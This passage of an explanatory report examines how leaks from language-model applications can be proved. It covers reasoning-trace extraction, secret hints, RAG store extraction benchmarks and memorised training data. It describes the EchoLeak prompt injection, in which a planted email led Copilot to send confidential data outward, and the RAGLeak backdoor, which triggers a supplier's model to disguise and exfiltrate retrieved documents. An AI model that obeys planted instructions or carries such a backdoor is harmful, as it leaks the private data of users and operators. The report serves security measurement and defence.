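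Other attacks give the attacker only a guess about another customer's text. Zhou and colleagues describe an attacker who observes other customers' use of a service through response times or encrypted traffic, without seeing any content. The evidence for the method is how often such guesses are right.

For response times, a tester can use two accounts. She flips a coin to decide which of two prompts to send from the first account. From the second she sends one of the same prompts, measures how fast the answer starts, and guesses which prompt is in the shared cache. Her record of the coin flips is the ground truth. If she gets $k$ of $N$ guesses right, the distance from chance, in standard deviations, is

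$$z = \frac{k - N/2}{\sqrt{N}/2}$$

With 65 right out of 100, $z$ is 3, and luck would produce a result that good only about once in several hundred tries.

That would prove the channel works, but any particular guess about a real customer could still be wrong. Suppose the test detects 95% of cached prompts and raises a false alarm for 5% of the others. An attacker who tries a thousand candidate prompts, only one of which is in the cache, can expect about fifty false alarms and one true hit. Repeating the measurements would remove many of the false alarms if the errors vary between attempts. Even a true hit shows only that somebody recently sent a request with the same opening, not who sent it.

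Encrypted traffic can also leak a model's answers. Services often send an answer piece by piece while the model is still writing it. Encryption hides the text, but the size of each packet can reveal roughly how long each piece is. Someone on the same network can record these sizes and use a language model to work out a text that fits them. The reconstructed answer could read well but name the wrong drug, because "ramipril" and "warfarin" both have eight letters.

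Researchers can measure how often this happens by attacking their own conversations, where they have the original answers. They have to choose between the same measures as with system prompts, and a reconstruction that names the wrong drug can still score well on general similarity. If the attacker intercepts a real customer's conversation, only the customer and the companies that handled it can check whether the reconstruction is right.

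### Hidden reasoning

A rival could train its own model on another model's hidden reasoning, which may also repeat users' private data. An outsider checking whether a supposed copy of that reasoning is genuine can usually compare it only with the billed token count and sometimes the provider's summary.

Qu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EchoCoT*, first tested their extraction method on three models that make their reasoning available. The attack did not use the true traces, but the researchers kept them for comparison. They counted a copy as near-verbatim if it passed two tests. At least 90% of the tokens in the true trace had to appear in exactly matching stretches of the copy, and the length error had to be no more than 0.1. If $|c|$ is the number of tokens in the true trace and $|\hat c|$ the number in the copy, the length error is

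$$E_{\text{len}} = \left|\frac{|\hat c|}{|c|} - 1\right|$$

On 360 test questions, the best version of the attack produced near-verbatim copies of the trace for 66.4% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 41.9% with GLM-5.2 and 30.8% with Qwen3.5-Plus. In one case, the true trace had 21,106 tokens and the copy had 21,109. Only three of the 1,132 lines differed, all in their notation for mathematical symbols.

The controls make these results convincing. Simply asking the models afterwards to write out their reasoning never produced a near-verbatim copy. In another test, on 100 questions, Qu and colleagues removed the original reasoning from the context before the model could repeat it, and the average success rate fell from 46% to zero. If the models had been solving the problems again, removing the first attempt should have made little difference.

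The attack may slightly change the reasoning it copies, because it adds instructions to the question. The model's final answers under attack still matched its answers to the plain question in 84% to 93% of cases.

Qu and colleagues then attacked five closed models from Google and Anthropic. They had no true traces for these models, so they could compare the copies only with the reported token counts and the summaries. On 400 questions per model, the share of copies within 10% of the reported length ranged from 9.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 36.5% for Gemini 2.5. The longest copy had 33,463 tokens, compared with a reported 32,948.

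Length alone proves little, since any two texts of 5,000 tokens have a length error of zero against each other. Results from the open models let us estimate how often length misleads in practice. Qu and colleagues asked each of these models 660 questions across all their datasets and sorted the failures by type. Some failed copies had about the right length but different wording. The numbers in this table are calculated from their percentages.

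| Model | Copies of about the right length | Of these, not near-verbatim |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 470 | 16 (3%) |
| GLM-5.2 | 318 | 27 (8%) |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 230 | 51 (22%) |

A match in length was therefore good evidence for DeepSeek but wrong more than one time in five for Qwen, and an outsider cannot tell which of the two Claude or Gemini resembles. The researchers had also tuned their attack to produce copies of the right length, and from each series of attempts they kept the copy closest to that length, so some of the agreement on the closed models comes from that choice.

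To check the content of copies within 30% of the reported length, a language model split the provider's summary into separate claims and looked for each in the copy. On average, it found support for 85% to 99% of the claims, depending on the model tested. A real copy would be expected to score this high, but a newly written solution to a maths problem could too, because the summary lists steps that another correct solution might also contain.

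Qu and colleagues call these measurements proxy estimates. They also point to odd behaviour in the extracted text as a sign that it is real. In one trace, Gemini 3.5 writes as if it were searching Google for the question, then switches to Chinese as it tries to recall a textbook. A polished explanation written afterwards would probably not contain such oddities. Still, a few passages that look genuine cannot prove that thousands of other tokens are exact copies.

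Qu and colleagues' token counts for the closed models were only approximate, because models cut text into tokens in different ways. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) improved the length test by having the model that produced the original reasoning also count the tokens in the copy. They tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 120 programming problems each, and most of the copies' counts were close to the originals'. They still write that they "cannot guarantee" that the copies match the private reasoning exactly.

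They also found text that would be almost impossible to guess. Developers often publish logs of their sessions with coding agents, and some of these logs contain encrypted hidden reasoning. The researchers recovered 315,320 pieces of reasoning from 6,708 such sessions and used a language model to search them for private details. It found 704 in the sessions of real users, including 62 API keys and 33 passwords.

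An API key is a long random string. A key of twenty characters, each a digit or an upper- or lower-case letter, has $62^{20}$ possible values, or about $7 \times 10^{35}$. A model is very unlikely to guess an application's key, so finding that key in the output is strong evidence of a leak, just as finding a deliberately planted canary would be.

Of the 704 items, 640 also appear in the visible part of the logs, where anyone can compare them. If the recovery step had no access to the visible chat, a matching key is very strong evidence that the step recovered real reasoning.

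The other 64 items are missing from the visible chat, so recovering them exposed information that the published conversation did not. They may have come from the agent's memory, or the users may have deleted them from the visible text before publishing the log. These items are also harder to verify, because a model could invent a name or even a plausible password, and the owner may have the only original. Even a confirmed key is weak evidence that the rest of the trace was recovered word for word.

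Panfilov and colleagues reported the flaw to the providers and afterwards could no longer carry out the same attacks. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RECAST*, later tried both groups' methods and a third on the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 through a standard chat interface, but none of the methods returned any reasoning. In one attempt the provider billed 9,949 tokens but sent only a final answer, which suggests that the model produced long reasoning that was kept hidden.

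This test used only one or two questions per method. The interface blocked some requests and did not return the data that other steps needed. The result therefore reflects that interface more than the model, which might leak its reasoning through a different interface.

Wang and colleagues reconstruct the hidden reasoning instead. They give a second model the question and the final answer and have it write a first-person solution that connects them. By default, if the solution is shorter than the answer, their software prompts the model for a longer one, so the solution's length is partly due to a software setting and is not evidence about the original reasoning. They treat the solution as a stand-in for the hidden reasoning and do not claim that it matches exactly.

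Qu and colleagues had tested a similar approach on the open models, using the question, the answer and a summary, and it never produced a near-verbatim copy. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that such text may still be good enough to train a rival model. Its usefulness for training therefore does not show that it matches the original.

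### Secrets that affect the text without appearing in it

In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave seven models a secret word in the system prompt, told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. None of the stories contained the word, but when it was "violin", Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about a woman who finds a stringed instrument, tightens its strings and plays a note with a bow.

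To measure such hints, the researchers showed a model two stories written with different secret words and asked which story went with one of the words. By default, the same model wrote the stories and made the choice. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Five of the seven models scored above that, from 64% for Grok 4 to 79% for Llama 4. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below it, at 42% and 45%. Their choices may also contain information about the secret word, because someone who knew that a model tended to be wrong could reverse its choices.

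The researchers chose the words, so they always knew the right answer. They tested each pair of stories in both orders because some readers strongly preferred one position. DeepSeek V3.2 had picked the first story 76% of the time in trials with only one order. The researchers also compared stories written with a secret to stories written without one. The readers for the same five models identified the right story 60% to 80% of the time.

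In a further control using short jokes, the readers scored between 46% and 55%, about the same as chance. Claude Opus 4.6 told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words, so the reader couldn't use the joke to tell those words apart.

The significance test probably makes the results look more certain than they are, because it treats each model's 420 trials as independent. Those trials reuse the same fifteen stories, which form 105 pairs, each tested in two orders and with either word as the target. A repetition with fifteen randomly chosen nouns provides better support. The effect was still present but weaker, at 60% to 70% for the four models that had scored highest.

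The stories still leaked information about the secret word when the models were told to avoid anything associated with it. For six of the seven models, the reader picked the right word less often than chance. For GPT-5.4 the reader was right only 9% of the time, so the opposite choice would have been right 91% of the time. Asked to hide "patience", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives too fast. Claude Sonnet 4.6 set at least ten of its fifteen stories in a lighthouse, but when the secret was "lighthouse" it chose a hospital waiting room.

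An attacker has a harder task than the readers in this test, who were given the right word and only had to match it to a story. When readers had to name the word themselves, with up to twenty guesses, they succeeded in 14 of 30 attempts for Claude Opus 4.6, one for GPT-5.4 and none for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even when they were given the word, readers picked the right story out of two 78% of the time. Those odds, about 3.5 to 1, are far too weak to prove what was in the context behind a particular story.

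Holtzman and West used single words and creative writing, and they expect that more constrained tasks may leak less. In their test with five-paragraph essays, only Llama 4 clearly scored above chance. The pharmacy's assistant mostly writes short, factual answers. To find out whether a confidential note about a cough-syrup recall affects those answers, a tester could run two copies of the assistant that differ only in that note. If a reader who doesn't know which copy wrote which answers can sort them by copy reliably better than chance, the note is leaking.

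## How can a disclosure of retrieved data be proved?

The pharmacy's system prompt goes into every context, but a leaflet or a stock list goes in only when the search picks it. A passage from the retrieval store leaks only if the *retriever*, the part of the application that searches the store, selects it and the model then reproduces it in an answer. An attack can succeed at one step and fail at the other, so a tester needs a measure for each.

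Suppose the store holds 1,000 records. Over a series of questions, a tester gets the retriever to fetch 200 different records, and the model reproduces 120 of them. If $D$ is the set of stored records, $R$ the set that the retriever fetched at least once and $L$ the set that the model reproduced, then

$$\frac{|L|}{|D|}=\frac{|R|}{|D|}\times\frac{|L|}{|R|}=\frac{200}{1000}\times\frac{120}{200}=12\%$$

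So 12% of the store leaked, but 60% of the retrieved records did. The pharmacy needs the first figure to know how much of its data leaked. The second matters more for choosing a remedy because it shows that, as with the medical agent's memory, the other 800 records stayed safe because the search didn't retrieve them, not because the model withheld them.

### When a disclosure is a breach

Showing retrieved text is often the purpose of the system. The pharmacy wants its assistant to look up leaflets and pass on their contents, so the assistant is working as intended when it gives a customer a leaflet word for word. A disclosure is a breach only if the recipient had no right to the passage.

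In the example, 90 of the 120 reproduced records might be public leaflets and the other 30 might be internal guidance for pharmacists. A customer who obtained all 120 would hold 30 records she should not have, or 3% of the store. If a pharmacist had received the same answers to the same questions, there would be no breach.

To prove the disclosure, the pharmacy needs more than a transcript of the chat. It also needs its access rules as they stood at the time, and a retrieval log that lists the account, the time and the exact passages for each request, because both the rules and the documents may have changed since then.

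Access rules can also be wrong. If someone saved a confidential price memo in a folder open to all staff, the software will show that a trainee had permission to read it, even though no manager meant to give him that permission. The log can prove that the assistant showed him the memo, but the managers will have to decide whether to call that a breach.

### The first studies

In *The Good and The Bad*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) counted the two steps separately. They built one store from about 500,000 emails from the energy company Enron and another from 200,000 conversations between doctors and patients. They then sent 250 prompts to each system, and the system fetched two documents for each prompt.

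With the Enron store and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the retriever fetched 452 different emails. The model copied at least 20 tokens directly from the data in response to 116 of the prompts (46%), which fits the researchers' description of the rate of copying as near 50%. The paper's table gives 122 different copied excerpts, though its text gives 112. If each of the 122 excerpts came from a different email, the model copied from 27% of the retrieved emails and about 0.02% of the emails in the store. An excerpt of 20 tokens may be only a sentence from a long email.

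The two steps partly interfered with each other. When the retriever fetched more documents per prompt, the number of leaked excerpts rose much more slowly than the number of documents, because the models tended to repeat part of one document and skip the rest. Long instructions to repeat the context also made the retriever find fewer documents, probably because it searched with the whole message, including the instructions. Zeng and colleagues also found that adding retrieved text made models less likely to output their training data.

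A model that seems to copy a text from the store may instead be reproducing it from its training data. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, tried to rule this out by filling their store with 1,165 Wikipedia articles created after 1 November 2023, which were probably not in the models' training data. Across ten models, the average ROUGE-L similarity between the output and the retrieved passages ranged from 46 to 99 out of 100. This measures only the second step, since it compares each answer with whatever the retriever fetched. When the store held the Harry Potter books instead, the scores of three Llama 2 models were about nine points higher on average. The researchers suspect that these models had been trained on the books.

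The same researchers tested custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people build around their own files. They report that each of the 25 GPTs they chose disclosed stored text within two queries. Only the builders had the uploaded files, so this result is weaker evidence than the tests on the researchers' own store.

They also measured how much of a store they could rebuild. Their *reconstruction rate* is the total length of the distinct extracted passages divided by the length of the original text. With 100 queries each, the rate was 41.73% for the first Harry Potter book (77,000 words), stored in someone else's custom GPT, and 3.22% for the Wikipedia articles (1,569,000 words), stored in one they had built themselves. The lower rate represents more text, about 50,000 words compared with 32,000. The formula compares only lengths, so someone must also check that the extracted passages occur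 in the original.

### A common benchmark

Later studies also used different stores, models and ways of counting, which made their results hard to compare. Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026; a different Qi) ran six attacks and four defences under the same conditions in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*. Their four main stores contained medical conversations, Enron emails, Harry Potter text and Pokémon articles. They tried three embedding models for search and four models for generating answers, including GPT-4o.

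The attacks differ mainly in how they choose queries. Three use random sentences, random tokens or queries aimed at random points in the embedding space. DGEA steers each query away from passages it has already obtained. CopyBreak alternates between looking for new topics and looking for text next to a passage it has found. IKEA uses ordinary-looking questions and never tells the model to repeat anything.

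For the first step, the benchmark divides the number of different target records retrieved by the number of retrievals, counting repeats. If $R_t$ is the set of records fetched for query $t$ and $D^*$ the set the attacker wants, the score is

$$E_R=\frac{\left|\left(\bigcup_t R_t\right)\cap D^*\right|}{\sum_t |R_t|}$$

This formula does not include the size of the store. Suppose the tester in the first example wanted any record and sent 100 queries that each fetched four records. The 400 retrievals returned 200 different records, so $E_R$ is 50%. The benchmark's combined score, which counts only records that the model also reproduced, is 120 out of 400, or 30%. A tester could therefore report the same leak as 12%, 30% or 60%.

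The table gives the average retrieval scores across the four main stores, first without a defence and then with a *threshold* that discards passages not similar enough to the query.

| Attack | $E_R$ without defence | $E_R$ with threshold |
|---|---|---|
| DGEA | 60.9% | 24.0% |
| Random points in embedding space | 56.9% | 28.7% |
| CopyBreak | 26.5% | 22.4% |
| IKEA | 24.5% | 31.3% |
| Random tokens | 20.3% | 11.2% |
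| Random sentences | 11.7% | 6.0% |

IKEA's score rose under the defence, but it may not have obtained more records. The threshold also removes retrievals from the denominator, so the score can rise while the number of different records falls. DGEA had the lead, but it did well only when the attacker used the same embedding model as the retriever, which an outsider usually doesn't know.

A test on Vietnamese medical questions shows most clearly why retrieval and reproduction need separate scores. The random-token attack kept getting the same few records and had a retrieval score of only 7.5%, but the model reproduced everything it was given word for word. IKEA's retrieval score was 24.2%, but its word-for-word reproduction score was about 2% because the model answered its questions in new words. The benchmark therefore also measures similarity of meaning.

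Qi and colleagues also report an attack success rate. They count a query as a success if a judge model finds the answer informative and the retriever fetched at least one target record. They intend the second condition to exclude invented answers, but it does not show that the model used the record. For example, a general answer about blood pressure that the judge found informative would count if the retriever had fetched a patient's record.

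A filter that rejects suspicious queries stopped most attacks but not IKEA. An instruction to withhold sensitive text reduced copying by most attacks but had less effect on IKEA. An instruction to summarise cut the random-token attack's word-for-word score in the Vietnamese test from 100% to 4.2%, but its retrieval score stayed at 7.5%. Raising the similarity threshold to 0.5 or more brought nearly all the retrieval scores close to zero, but ordinary searches then missed relevant passages. The researchers conclude that no single defence provides complete protection.

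### How much of the store leaked?

Measuring what share of a store has leaked requires knowing what the store contains. In *SNAPRAG*, Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues (2026) built five test systems with 1,000 documents each, so they could calculate this share. Their attack recovered between 68.5% and 96.9% of each store with 1,000 or 2,000 queries. When a safety model screened the requests and answers, the range was 50.7% to 96.3%.

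These percentages depend on a generous rule. A stored document counts as recovered if some extracted text has a ROUGE-L score above 0.5 against it, using a version of the score that also penalises added text. Two pharmacy records might read "Mrs Patel collected 30 tablets of ramipril 5 mg on 3 May" and "Mr Jones collected 30 tablets of ramipril 10 mg on 6 May". They share eight of their twelve words in the same order, for a score of 0.67, so an attacker who got only Mrs Patel's record would be credited with both. When the stored documents are forms, a tester should match names, doses and dates instead.

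A real attacker can't calculate this share, as Coşğun and colleagues note. The attacker also can't assume that an attack has recovered everything when it runs out of queries. On one of the test systems, an older attack called RAGThief stopped by itself after 350 queries with 16.5% of the store, while SNAPRAG recovered 69.7% of the same store.

An attacker could roughly estimate the store's size with the method ecologists use to count fish. If one series of questions yields 200 records, a separate series yields 150, and 50 are in both, the estimate is $200\times150/50=600$ records. This estimate will usually be too low, because some records come up for many questions and others for almost none. If the store actually held 1,000 records, the attacker would think the first series had extracted 33% of them when it had extracted only 20%.

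### A planted document

In all these tests, the attacker is a user who asks questions and reads the answers, but an outsider with no account may also be able to put a document where the retriever will find it. Suppose a wholesaler emails the pharmacy a brochure that contains hidden instructions. A manager later asks an internal assistant about purchase prices, and the retriever fetches the brochure along with the confidential price memo. The model follows the instructions and puts figures from the memo into a web address on the wholesaler's server. When software opens that address, the wholesaler receives the figures.

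EchoLeak was a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails, files and chats. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how the research group Aim Labs found it. "Zero-click" means the victim does not have to click anything. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral) reports that a single email was enough, and that the attack got past both Microsoft's detector for injected instructions and its removal of links. Willison's blog post, which has the same title as Ravia's, compares it to earlier attacks on a dozen products, all of which combined private data, text from an untrusted source and a way to send data out.

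Checking whether the user had a right to the documents would not have revealed this attack. In the pharmacy's case, the manager is allowed to read the price memo, so her account's retrieval log looks normal. The wholesaler, who had no right to the memo, never logged in. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* quotes the researchers' view that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data. An investigator therefore needs to know where each passage in the context came from and what the application sent to outside addresses.

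There is strong public evidence that the flaw existed. Aim reported it to Microsoft in January 2025 and released the details after the fix, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Microsoft confirmed it in entry CVE-2025-32711, dated 11 June 2025, in the CVE list, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. According to the entry, which GCVE (2025) reproduces, an unauthorised attacker could use the flaw to disclose information over a network. Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, partly because the database did not count effects beyond the vulnerable component. These ratings describe the damage the flaw could do and are not evidence that anyone lost data.

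There is no public evidence that anyone used the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw to steal data. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited it in real attacks. An assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, dated 14 June 2025, also lists no exploitation. Outsiders cannot check this because Copilot and its logs are on Microsoft's servers. They also can't repeat the original attack, because Microsoft has replaced the vulnerable version.

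### A tampered model

The attacker may also be the model's supplier. *RAGLeak* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who trains a model with a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off, and offers it to developers without knowing anything about their retrieval stores. Once a developer has put the model into an application, the attacker sends a question containing the trigger, and the model returns the retrieved documents in a disguised form that the attacker can convert back into text. Without the trigger, the model performed its normal tasks about as well as an untampered one, so ordinary quality tests would probably not expose the backdoor.

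The researchers tested three small models on medical conversations, Enron emails and program code. They counted an attack as successful if the recovered text had a ROUGE-L score above 0.5 against the retrieved documents. Between 58% and 100% of attempts succeeded. Further training on clean data did not reliably remove the backdoor.

Comparing outputs with stored documents can miss this leak completely. In tests, a defence that blocks answers resembling the retrieved text reduced the success rate of an older backdoor, which copies documents word for word, to zero, but had no effect on RAGLeak. Two other detectors lowered RAGLeak's success rate by at most ten percentage points. If the pharmacy searched its chat logs for sentences from its internal guidance, it might therefore find none even though the assistant had disclosed whole documents. RAGLeak could also disguise a canary placed in the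 guidance.

As a negative control, the study also tested untampered models that nobody was attacking. Their success rate was at most 1% on the medical and email data but 40% to 44% on program code, probably because a coding assistant reuses retrieved code in its normal work. RAGLeak's 86% to 88% on code is about twice as high, but much of it may not be due to the backdoor. An older backdoor that paraphrases documents scored only 10% to 29% on code, lower than the untampered models.

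Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the full range of access controls. If the retriever searches only documents the user is allowed to read, the trigger can extract only those, and the attacker would need an account with wider access to get more.

An operator who suspects a backdoor can run a logged request, with its retrieved passages, on both the supplied model and a trusted copy of the original. If only the supplied model repeatedly returns strange strings, and they decode to the retrieved passages, that is very strong evidence of tampering.

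### Who can check what

The table assumes that the operator keeps complete logs of retrieved passages and outputs. Many of its entries would be "no" otherwise.

| Question | Outside observer | Operator | Document's owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the retriever select the passage? | No, can only infer it from the answer | Yes, from the retrieval log | Not without the operator's log |
| Did the model reproduce it? | Only with a copy of the document | Yes, though a disguised copy is hard to recognise | Yes, given the output |
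| What share of the store leaked? | No | Yes, after matching outputs to records | No, only what share of its own documents |
| Did the recipient have a right to it? | Seldom | Usually, from the access rules | Yes, as far as its own permission goes |

An outside observer who has a copy of a document, perhaps because he planted it, can show that the assistant can reproduce it. For other records, he depends on the pharmacy to check them against its stored data, and it may not want to publish the result.

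The publisher of the leaflets can recognise its own text in an answer, but it may need a canary in the copy it licenses to the pharmacy to tell where the text came from. Qi, Zhang and colleagues suggest that copyright owners could also question an application about their works to see how much of the text it holds. If the publisher only wants to know whether a leaflet is in the store, a membership test is enough.

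The publisher and the pharmacy may also disagree about what counts as a breach. A licence might let the assistant show a customer the leaflet she needs but forbid the pharmacy from handing over the whole collection. Somebody who collected 600 leaflets, one question at a time, would break none of the pharmacy's access rules, so the publisher would have to add up the answers in the log to show that its collection had leaked.

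## When does a model's output prove that it memorised training data?

The pharmacy can check its retrieval log to see whether a passage came from its store, but training data have no such log. Suppose a customer asks the assistant about a cough, and the answer includes sixty words about a bad night in a Leeds hospital that match a 2019 forum post exactly. The provider keeps its training set secret and may have deleted its copy of the post. Anyone who wants to show that the model memorised the post has to argue from the match:

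1. The passage is so long and distinctive that the model would almost never write it by chance.
2. The passage was not in the context. The customer had not pasted it in, the retriever had not fetched it, and no tool had looked it up on the web.
3. The wording therefore came from the parameters, which training fixed. So the post, or something very like it, was in the training data.

The pharmacy can check the second step in its logs, but the first is a matter of probability. The chance that a model writes a particular passage is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token. Suppose a model that had never met the post would give each of fifty tokens a probability of 0.3. For a software licence, which follows a familiar pattern, the figure might be 0.95:

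$$0.3^{50}\approx 7\times 10^{-27}\qquad\qquad 0.95^{50}\approx 0.08$$

Chance can't explain the match with the post, but a model could produce the licence without having memorised it about one time in thirteen. Short matches are also weak evidence of memorisation, because a model would produce five tokens of the post by chance about once in 400 tries.

The third step is harder when the text is common. If the assistant writes that customers should keep a medicine out of the sight and reach of children, it may well have memorised the sentence, but thousands of leaflets contain it, so the match doesn't show that any particular leaflet was in the training data. Such text is easy to find in tests. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) looked for passages that a small open model could complete word for word, and many were software licences and other boilerplate.

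### Completing text that was not in the training data

Even a long match doesn't prove that the exact passage was in the training set. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages, gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document, and recorded the cases where it produced the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion parameters did so for 151,598 passages. The researchers then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch.

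The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages word for word. Liu and colleagues searched the original data for a random sample of these completed passages and found near-duplicates of every one, which had not been deleted because they differed slightly. For example, a famous quotation may appear on many pages with different punctuation.

When the researchers instead deleted any stretch of text that shared just five consecutive tokens with a passage, the share fell to about 1%. What remained was mostly predictable, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no case of a model composing a distinctive passage that matched by accident.

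In a further experiment, the researchers took three texts too recent for the models to have learned and made up to 2,000 altered copies of each, replacing tokens at random in some and switching letters between upper and lower case in others. No copy shared a long run of tokens with the original, but after a little training on the copies, several models could reproduce the original exactly. A provider could therefore truthfully state that a passage appears nowhere in its training data, even though its model learned to reproduce the passage from that data.

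Despite these results, a long, distinctive match is still strong evidence that the wording reached the model through training. It is weaker evidence about which document the wording came from. The patient in the Leeds hospital may not care whether the model learned her story from the forum or from someone who quoted her, but the difference would matter to the forum's owner if he wanted to prove that the provider had copied his site.

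The retrained models had at most 2.8 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models. In the experiment with altered copies, larger models were generally better at recovering the original, so commercial models may be able to write more text that their training sets don't literally contain.

### The standard test

Researchers who have the training set can test memorisation directly. They take a passage of 100 tokens from it, give the model the first 50, and check whether it produces the next 50 verbatim. Fifty tokens are roughly 38 English words. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, call this *discoverable extraction*. If $a$ is the first half of the passage, $b$ the second, and $\mathrm{Gen}$ the model's output for a given input, the passage passes when

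$$\mathrm{Gen}(a)=b$$

The test measures what someone can get when they already have half the passage, but an attacker often has none of it. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses a separate term, *extractable memorisation*, for text that an attacker can obtain without access to the training set.

In the usual version of the test, the software always picks the most likely next token, and the model gets one try. This can miss memorised text. In an example from Hayes and colleagues, Pythia 12B correctly reproduced the first 36 tokens of a passage's second half. The next correct token was only the second most likely, so the software picked a different one, and the rest of the output no longer matched the passage. When the software instead picked each token at random from the 40 most likely, in proportion to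 their probabilities, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole passage. A user could expect to see it after about six tries.

The researchers therefore ask how many tries it takes to obtain the passage at least once with a chosen probability. If $p_z$ is the chance of success on a single try, the chance that $n$ independent tries all fail is $(1-p_z)^n$. To succeed at least once with probability $p$, one needs

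$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-p_z)}$$

Suppose the model produces the forum post once in 1,000 samples on average, so that $p_z=0.001$.

| Number of tries | Chance of obtaining the post at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 693 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 2,302 | 90% |

The standard test would almost certainly record this post as not memorised. Yet a success rate of one in 1,000 over fifty tokens means the model gives each token an average probability of about 0.87. That is far too high for a distinctive story that was not in its training data. It would be unremarkable for a licence, so the tester still needs to know how probable the passage would be under a model that was not trained on it.

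A rate of one in 1,000 matters more for judging the risk, because an attacker with 1,000 different outputs has to recognise the right one. Hayes and colleagues point out that this can be easy for a card number or phone number, which the attacker can check elsewhere. They deliberately recommend no values of $n$ and $p$, since a risk that is tolerable for a stock phrase may not be for someone's private details.

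A tester who can see the token probabilities can calculate $p_z$ from a single query by multiplying them. A tester who sees only text has to estimate it by counting how often the post appears across many samples, and this estimate is unreliable when the post rarely appears. If the post appeared once in 1,000 samples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between one in 40,000 and one in 180.

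### Canaries and exposure

Canaries, which are random sequences planted in training data, remove the doubt about whether a model could have guessed the text. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) measured how strongly a trained model favoured the canaries they had planted over sequences they could have planted but did not.

In one test, the planted sentence was "The random number is 281265017". Nine digits allow a billion possible sentences, and the researchers ranked them by how likely the model found each one. A canary's *exposure* is

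$$\text{exposure}=\log_2(\text{number of candidates})-\log_2(\text{rank of the canary})$$

The planted number ranked first, so its exposure was

$$\log_2(10^9)-\log_2(1)\approx 29.9-0=29.9\ \text{bits}$$

That is the highest possible value with a billion candidates. A canary ranked 1,000th would have an exposure of about 19.9 bits, and one in the middle of the list would have an exposure of 1 bit. If the model had learned nothing about the number, it would rank first by chance once in a billion tests. The other candidates therefore serve as a negative control. In this test, the model assigned the planted number about 15 times the probability of the runner-up, which differed by one digit.

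The model had about 600,000 parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and was trained on only 5 megabytes of financial news. It was still much too small to store all of that text, so a model doesn't need room for its whole training set to memorise a particular secret. Good performance on ordinary tests doesn't rule out memorisation either. Carlini and colleagues trained two models to almost the same accuracy with different settings, and one memorised canaries far more strongly than the other.

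Exposure measures how much a training method leads a model to memorise rare text. It cannot show that the model memorised any real customer's details, and the model might seldom write even a canary that ranks first. The pharmacy could plant a few canaries in its old chats before fine-tuning a model on them, then discard the model if the canaries' exposure was high. An outsider could not run this test, because it requires control of the training data and access to the model's probabilities.

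### Matching outputs to the web

For most commercial models, outsiders don't have the training set and haven't planted a canary in it. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues faced this problem in 2020 with GPT-2, whose training text OpenAI had collected from the web but not released. According to Nasr and colleagues, Carlini's team prompted the model with short strings from the internet and searched Google by hand for its output. The team confirmed about 600 memorised sequences, or roughly 0.00001% of the training set.

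Other researchers, using the standard test with known training text, had found that many models memorised about 1% of their training data. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether the attack on GPT-2 had found so much less because it was bad at extracting memorised text, or because it had extracted plenty that nobody could confirm. They ran the same attack on nine models with public training sets and used software to search those sets for every output. Each model yielded between several hundred thousand and several million distinct 50-token sequences from its training set. The low figure for GPT-2 was therefore mostly due to the difficulty of checking its outputs.

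They then attacked the GPT-3.5 Turbo version of ChatGPT. Since its training set was secret, they merged several public collections of web text into a nine-terabyte substitute. An output counted as memorised if it shared at least 50 consecutive tokens with this collection and was not a trivial pattern, such as a list of numbers. They obtained more than 10,000 memorised examples for about $200.

The researchers chose the threshold of 50 tokens after comparing new articles with an older collection of web text. Apart from direct quotations, they found no shared run longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe. Their requests to ChatGPT did not contain the matching passages, so the model could not have copied them from the context. A match with the substitute collection shows that the text existed independently of the model, but not that OpenAI used that collection. The researchers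 could not count reproduced pages that were missing from the nine-terabyte collection, so the true number was probably higher.

The same experiment also shows that a model can have memorised training data even if it rarely outputs any in ordinary use. This version of ChatGPT normally produced so little training text that it looked about 50 times more private than any earlier model, but the attack raised the rate 150-fold. The attack did not work on the other commercial models the researchers tried, and they gave OpenAI 90 days to address the weakness before publishing.

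Estimates of the total amount of memorised text are also likely to be too low. The fish-counting method that could give an attacker a rough size for a retrieval store works badly here because models produce some memorised passages far more often than others. Nasr and colleagues preferred an estimator based on how often new passages turn up, but it also gave figures below the true total when it had too little data.

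### Whole books from commercial models

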